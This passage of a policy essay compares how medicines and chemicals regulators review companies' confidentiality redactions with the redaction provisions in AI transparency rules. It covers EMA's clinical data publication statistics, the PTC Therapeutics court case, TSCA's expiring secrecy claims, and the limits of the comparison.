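According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, a black box with a red label marks each redaction of commercial information. EMA's publication policy also covers refused and withdrawn applications, so a company can't keep its trials private by withdrawing. No AI rule requires a developer to publish test results for a model it decides not to release.

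### How much did companies try to cut?

EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the 54 applications, totalling 1.3 million pages, that EMA published in the first year. Companies made 454 requests to redact commercial information, counting each item once per document. EMA accepted 109 (24%) and rejected the other 345.

| Reason for rejection | Requests |
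|---|---|
| Insufficient justification | 216 |
| Information already public | 172 |
| Nothing innovative in the information | 61 |
| Public interest | 57 |
| Irrelevant justification | 50 |

Half of the rejected requests concerned information that was already public, so the companies evidently hadn't checked. The largest group, requests with too little justification, is harder to interpret. Some of these may have covered genuine secrets that the companies defended badly, so the rejections don't show that three-quarters of the claims were false. But if nobody had checked the same requests, more than four times as many cuts would have gone through.

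Most of the redactions that EMA accepted concerned methods, recipes or plans. Thirty-nine covered the exact composition of a product, 24 covered laboratory methods and 18 covered future development. None of the accepted categories covered findings about safety or effectiveness. This somewhat supports the presumption, discussed earlier, that AI developers should publish their findings about risk and withhold only the methods behind them.

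In the end, commercial cuts affected only 134 pages, or 0.01% of the total. That percentage is a poor measure of how much the cuts matter, because a study report can run to thousands of pages of tables and a single hidden line might be the important one. It also excludes the far larger cuts made to protect patients' identities. In 27 of the 54 applications, companies removed every case narrative, the account of what happened to an individual patient. A doctor might need those accounts to judge whether the drug caused a death.

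EMA gives companies guidance on protecting patients' identities but leaves the choice of method largely to them. Privacy is a good reason to redact, and some of these trials were so small that a neighbour could recognise a patient. Still, the contrast suggests that redactions may grow most on the ground that reviewers examine least, which in AI documents would probably be security.

Companies later asked for commercial redactions less often. Quigley reported that EMA published 46 sets of COVID-19 documents in 2022. Companies proposed commercial redactions in seven of them, compared with 28 of the 54 sets in the first year, and EMA accepted redactions in three. The companies may have learned from earlier rejections, or they may have wanted to look open about pandemic vaccines and treatments.

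A strict review of redactions gives companies a reason to write less in the first place. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports a senior Janssen official's advice that the safest way to protect a secret was to leave it out of the report. Birch, the invented developer, left out its monitor's miss rate by never writing it down. Drug companies have less room to omit information, because international guidelines set out what each section of a study report should contain, and EMA's scientists can ask about gaps before they recommend approval.

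EMA has also struggled to find staff for this work. In the first year it couldn't meet its original deadline of 60 days after the approval decision. It suspended the policy in December 2018 as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, according to Quigley's *Policy 0070 relaunch* (2023). It made an exception for COVID-19 products from 2020, and resumed publication for other new medicines that received opinions from September 2023 onwards. In 2025 it published 2.4 million pages, according to EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026). But staff hadn't started on 421 queued requests for documents under the EU's general access law, nearly as many as the 475 requests that EMA closed that year.

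### PTC Therapeutics v EMA

The access law is separate from Policy 0070, and a journalist would use the same law to ask the Commission for a Model Report. PTC Therapeutics went to court to stop EMA from releasing a clinical study report under this law. The report was on Translarna, the company's treatment for a form of muscular dystrophy. In a parallel case, MSD's animal health business objected to the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. EMA had already approved both medicines and had redacted parts of the reports. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the companies argued that the entire reports should be presumed confidential.

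The Court ruled for EMA in January 2020, disagreeing with its own Advocate General, the independent adviser who gives an opinion before the judges decide (Bore, 2020, *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*). According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, the main holding was that EMA did not have to apply a presumption of confidentiality. EMA could examine the reports passage by passage, and a company that wanted a passage kept secret had to explain specifically how its release would do harm. A general warning that rivals might misuse the data wasn't enough.

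By the same reasoning, an AI developer probably couldn't insist that the Commission treat a whole Model Report as secret. The ruling is less useful to the journalist, because it limits what a company can demand but doesn't stop an agency from arguing for its own presumption of confidentiality. EMA wanted to release the reports in that case, but the Commission might not want to release a Model Report.

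### Chemicals: claims that expire

The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the EPA demand information from companies that make industrial chemicals, and section 14 governs what they may keep secret. Before 2016, a company's claim usually stood unless the EPA challenged it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information companies claimed as confidential. The EPA believed some claims were unwarranted, but challenging them took a lot of staff time. In 2010 the EPA's inspector general found that its procedures tended to put protecting industry's information ahead of giving the public access to health and safety studies.

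Congress rewrote section 14 in June 2016. A company now has to claim confidentiality when it submits the information. It must state, among other things, that it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, that release would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that it has reason to believe rivals couldn't readily work it out by reverse engineering. It must also substantiate the claim in writing, unless the information belongs to an exempt category such as manufacturing processes, customers or production volumes.

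Health and safety studies are largely outside this protection. If a chemical is on the market, or if the law required the company to test it or notify the EPA about it, the EPA may release the study and its data. It must still withhold anything that would reveal how the company makes the chemical or the proportions in a mixture. So if a chemical's name would reveal the process, the public might see alarming results without learning which substance produced them.

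The EPA normally has 90 days to decide on a claim. It must review every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market, and a representative sample of at least 25% of the other claims that companies have to substantiate. If it rejects a claim, it notifies the company before releasing anything, and the company can sue to prevent the release.

Reviewing a random sample of secrecy claims can discourage unjustified ones, even though most claims are not reviewed. If a document contains ten unjustified claims and the EPA reviews a random quarter of all claims, the chance that it misses all ten is about 6% (0.75^10), so the company has about a 94% chance of losing at least one.

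Claims also expire after ten years unless the company renews them, except for those in the exempt categories, which never expire. The first claims expired on 22 June 2026, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). *TSCA CBI Re-substantiation*, a guide by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, describes the renewal process. The EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires. The company must apply at least 30 days before expiry and justify the secrecy again, and the EPA must decide before the claim expires. If the EPA agrees, the claim lasts another ten years.

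In April 2026 the EPA published a list of the claims due to expire by the end of July, and it updates the list every month (EPA, 2026). *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, warns that if a company misses the deadline, the EPA may release its information without further notice. Because a company loses protection unless it applies to keep it, officials don't have to search for old claims that no longer matter.

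It is too early to tell how many companies will apply for renewal or how strictly the EPA will judge their applications. The audits of 2005 and 2010 help explain why Congress changed the law, but they can't show whether the new version works better.

### The four devices in AI rules

Between them, the two regimes use four devices to control secrecy claims.

| Device | Medicines (EMA) | Chemicals (EPA) | AI rules |
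|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence that can't be secret** | Clinical data, as a general rule with exceptions | Health and safety studies, except process and mixture details | None |
| **Written justification** | Every commercial cut | Claims outside the exempt categories | California and New York: a public description, as far as the secret allows. EU Code: none for summaries |
| **Review by an official** | Every commercial cut | Identities of marketed chemicals, and at least 25% of other substantiated claims | None required |
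| **Expiry date** | Only for some temporary cuts | Ten years, renewable | None |

The chemicals law removes a whole class of evidence from protection, with a narrow exception for methods. The AI rules in California and New York have no equivalent, and let a developer redact any fact to which a permitted ground applies. The closest thing is Amodei's voluntary promise that Anthropic won't redact its embedded reviewers' findings merely because they are unfavourable. A legislature that wanted more could follow the drafting of the chemicals law.

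California and New York do have the second device, but different people read the justification. EMA's staff have the unredacted report and can reject a poor explanation, whereas readers of a redacted framework have only the explanation. Insufficient justification was the most common reason for EMA's rejections, even though the companies knew an official would read what they wrote. AI developers have less reason to take care, because their readers can't reject anything. The EU has this device only for proceedings against a developer, and the Commission may choose whether to use it.

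The most serious gap is the lack of official review. The AI Office, much like the EPA before 2016, can check companies' cuts but is not required to. It could start by checking a random quarter of them, which would take far less work than EMA's full review, but signatories would first have to mark their cuts. Illinois's auditors may take on some of this work from 2028, if their audits cover redactions.

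METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the nearest AI equivalent to these checks so far. METR broadly accepted all five redactions in the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, whereas EMA rejected three-quarters of the redaction requests it received in the first year of its policy on publishing clinical data. Anthropic may have made better claims, since a company that invites a reviewer has reason to. But unlike a medicines regulator, METR couldn't overrule a redaction and depended on Anthropic for future access.

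No AI rule makes a redaction expire, and a developer may delete the full text once SB 53's five-year retention period ends. Ten years would be far too long for most commercial secrets about AI models, which developers often replace within a year. These secrets would be better suited to redactions that expire on a condition of the kind Navaie proposes, such as the model's withdrawal. EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance on the implementation* (2024) introduces something similar, temporary redactions for interim results from blinded trials, in which publishing early could reveal who is receiving the real treatment.

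### Where the comparison fails

Medicines and chemicals regulators can rely on agreed test methods. A reviewer of a clinical study report knows which sections to expect and what an ordinary trial looks like, so unusual gaps are easy to notice. Frontier AI has only proposals, such as the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues for biology and chemistry tests. An official checking the redactions in a Model Report would often have no settled view of what the complete version should contain, and would find it harder to notice a test that the developer never ran.

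EMA also has far more leverage, because companies can't sell a new medicine in the EU without approval, whereas AI developers need no such approval to release a model. By EMA's account, every company complied with the publication policy in its first year. EMA's reviewers also work alongside scientists who have spent months on the same application. Even so, EMA suspended the policy for most medicines for nearly five years when it had other priorities, so a small AI regulator might not keep up such checks for long.

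Drug companies have some protection after publication that AI developers lack. EMA's terms of use forbid anyone to use the published reports to support their own application to sell a medicine, and EU law generally stops makers of generic copies from relying on the original company's trials for eight years. Rivals read the reports. In a 2017 EMA survey of its website's users, about 62% of the 131 respondents worked in or for the pharmaceutical industry, and one of them gave "competitor review" as a reason for visiting. But a drug company that learns from a rival's trial must still run its own. An AI developer could apply a competitor's training method as soon as it read about it, so AI companies have a stronger case for keeping their methods secret.

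The biggest difference is that a published trial seldom helps an attacker. EMA's definition of confidential information concerns economic interests, and if EMA wrongly publishes a laboratory method, a company loses some money, whereas nobody could undo the harm if an AI regulator wrongly published a working route to a pathogen. An AI regulator should therefore accept security redactions more readily than EMA accepts commercial ones, and a 24% acceptance rate would be a bad target. It would also need staff with knowledge of weapons and computer security to judge these redactions.

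Some of EMA's checks would still work for security claims. An official can ask whether the information is already public, which was the problem with half of the requests EMA rejected. Quigley also told companies to avoid redacting entire paragraphs or pages, and AI developers could usually do the same.

EMA's timetable would need to change most for AI. It publishes up to 120 days after the committee's opinion, and by then an AI developer may have released a more capable model. A review on that schedule would come too late for a model's first users, but the developer would still decide what to redact knowing that someone with the full text would check.
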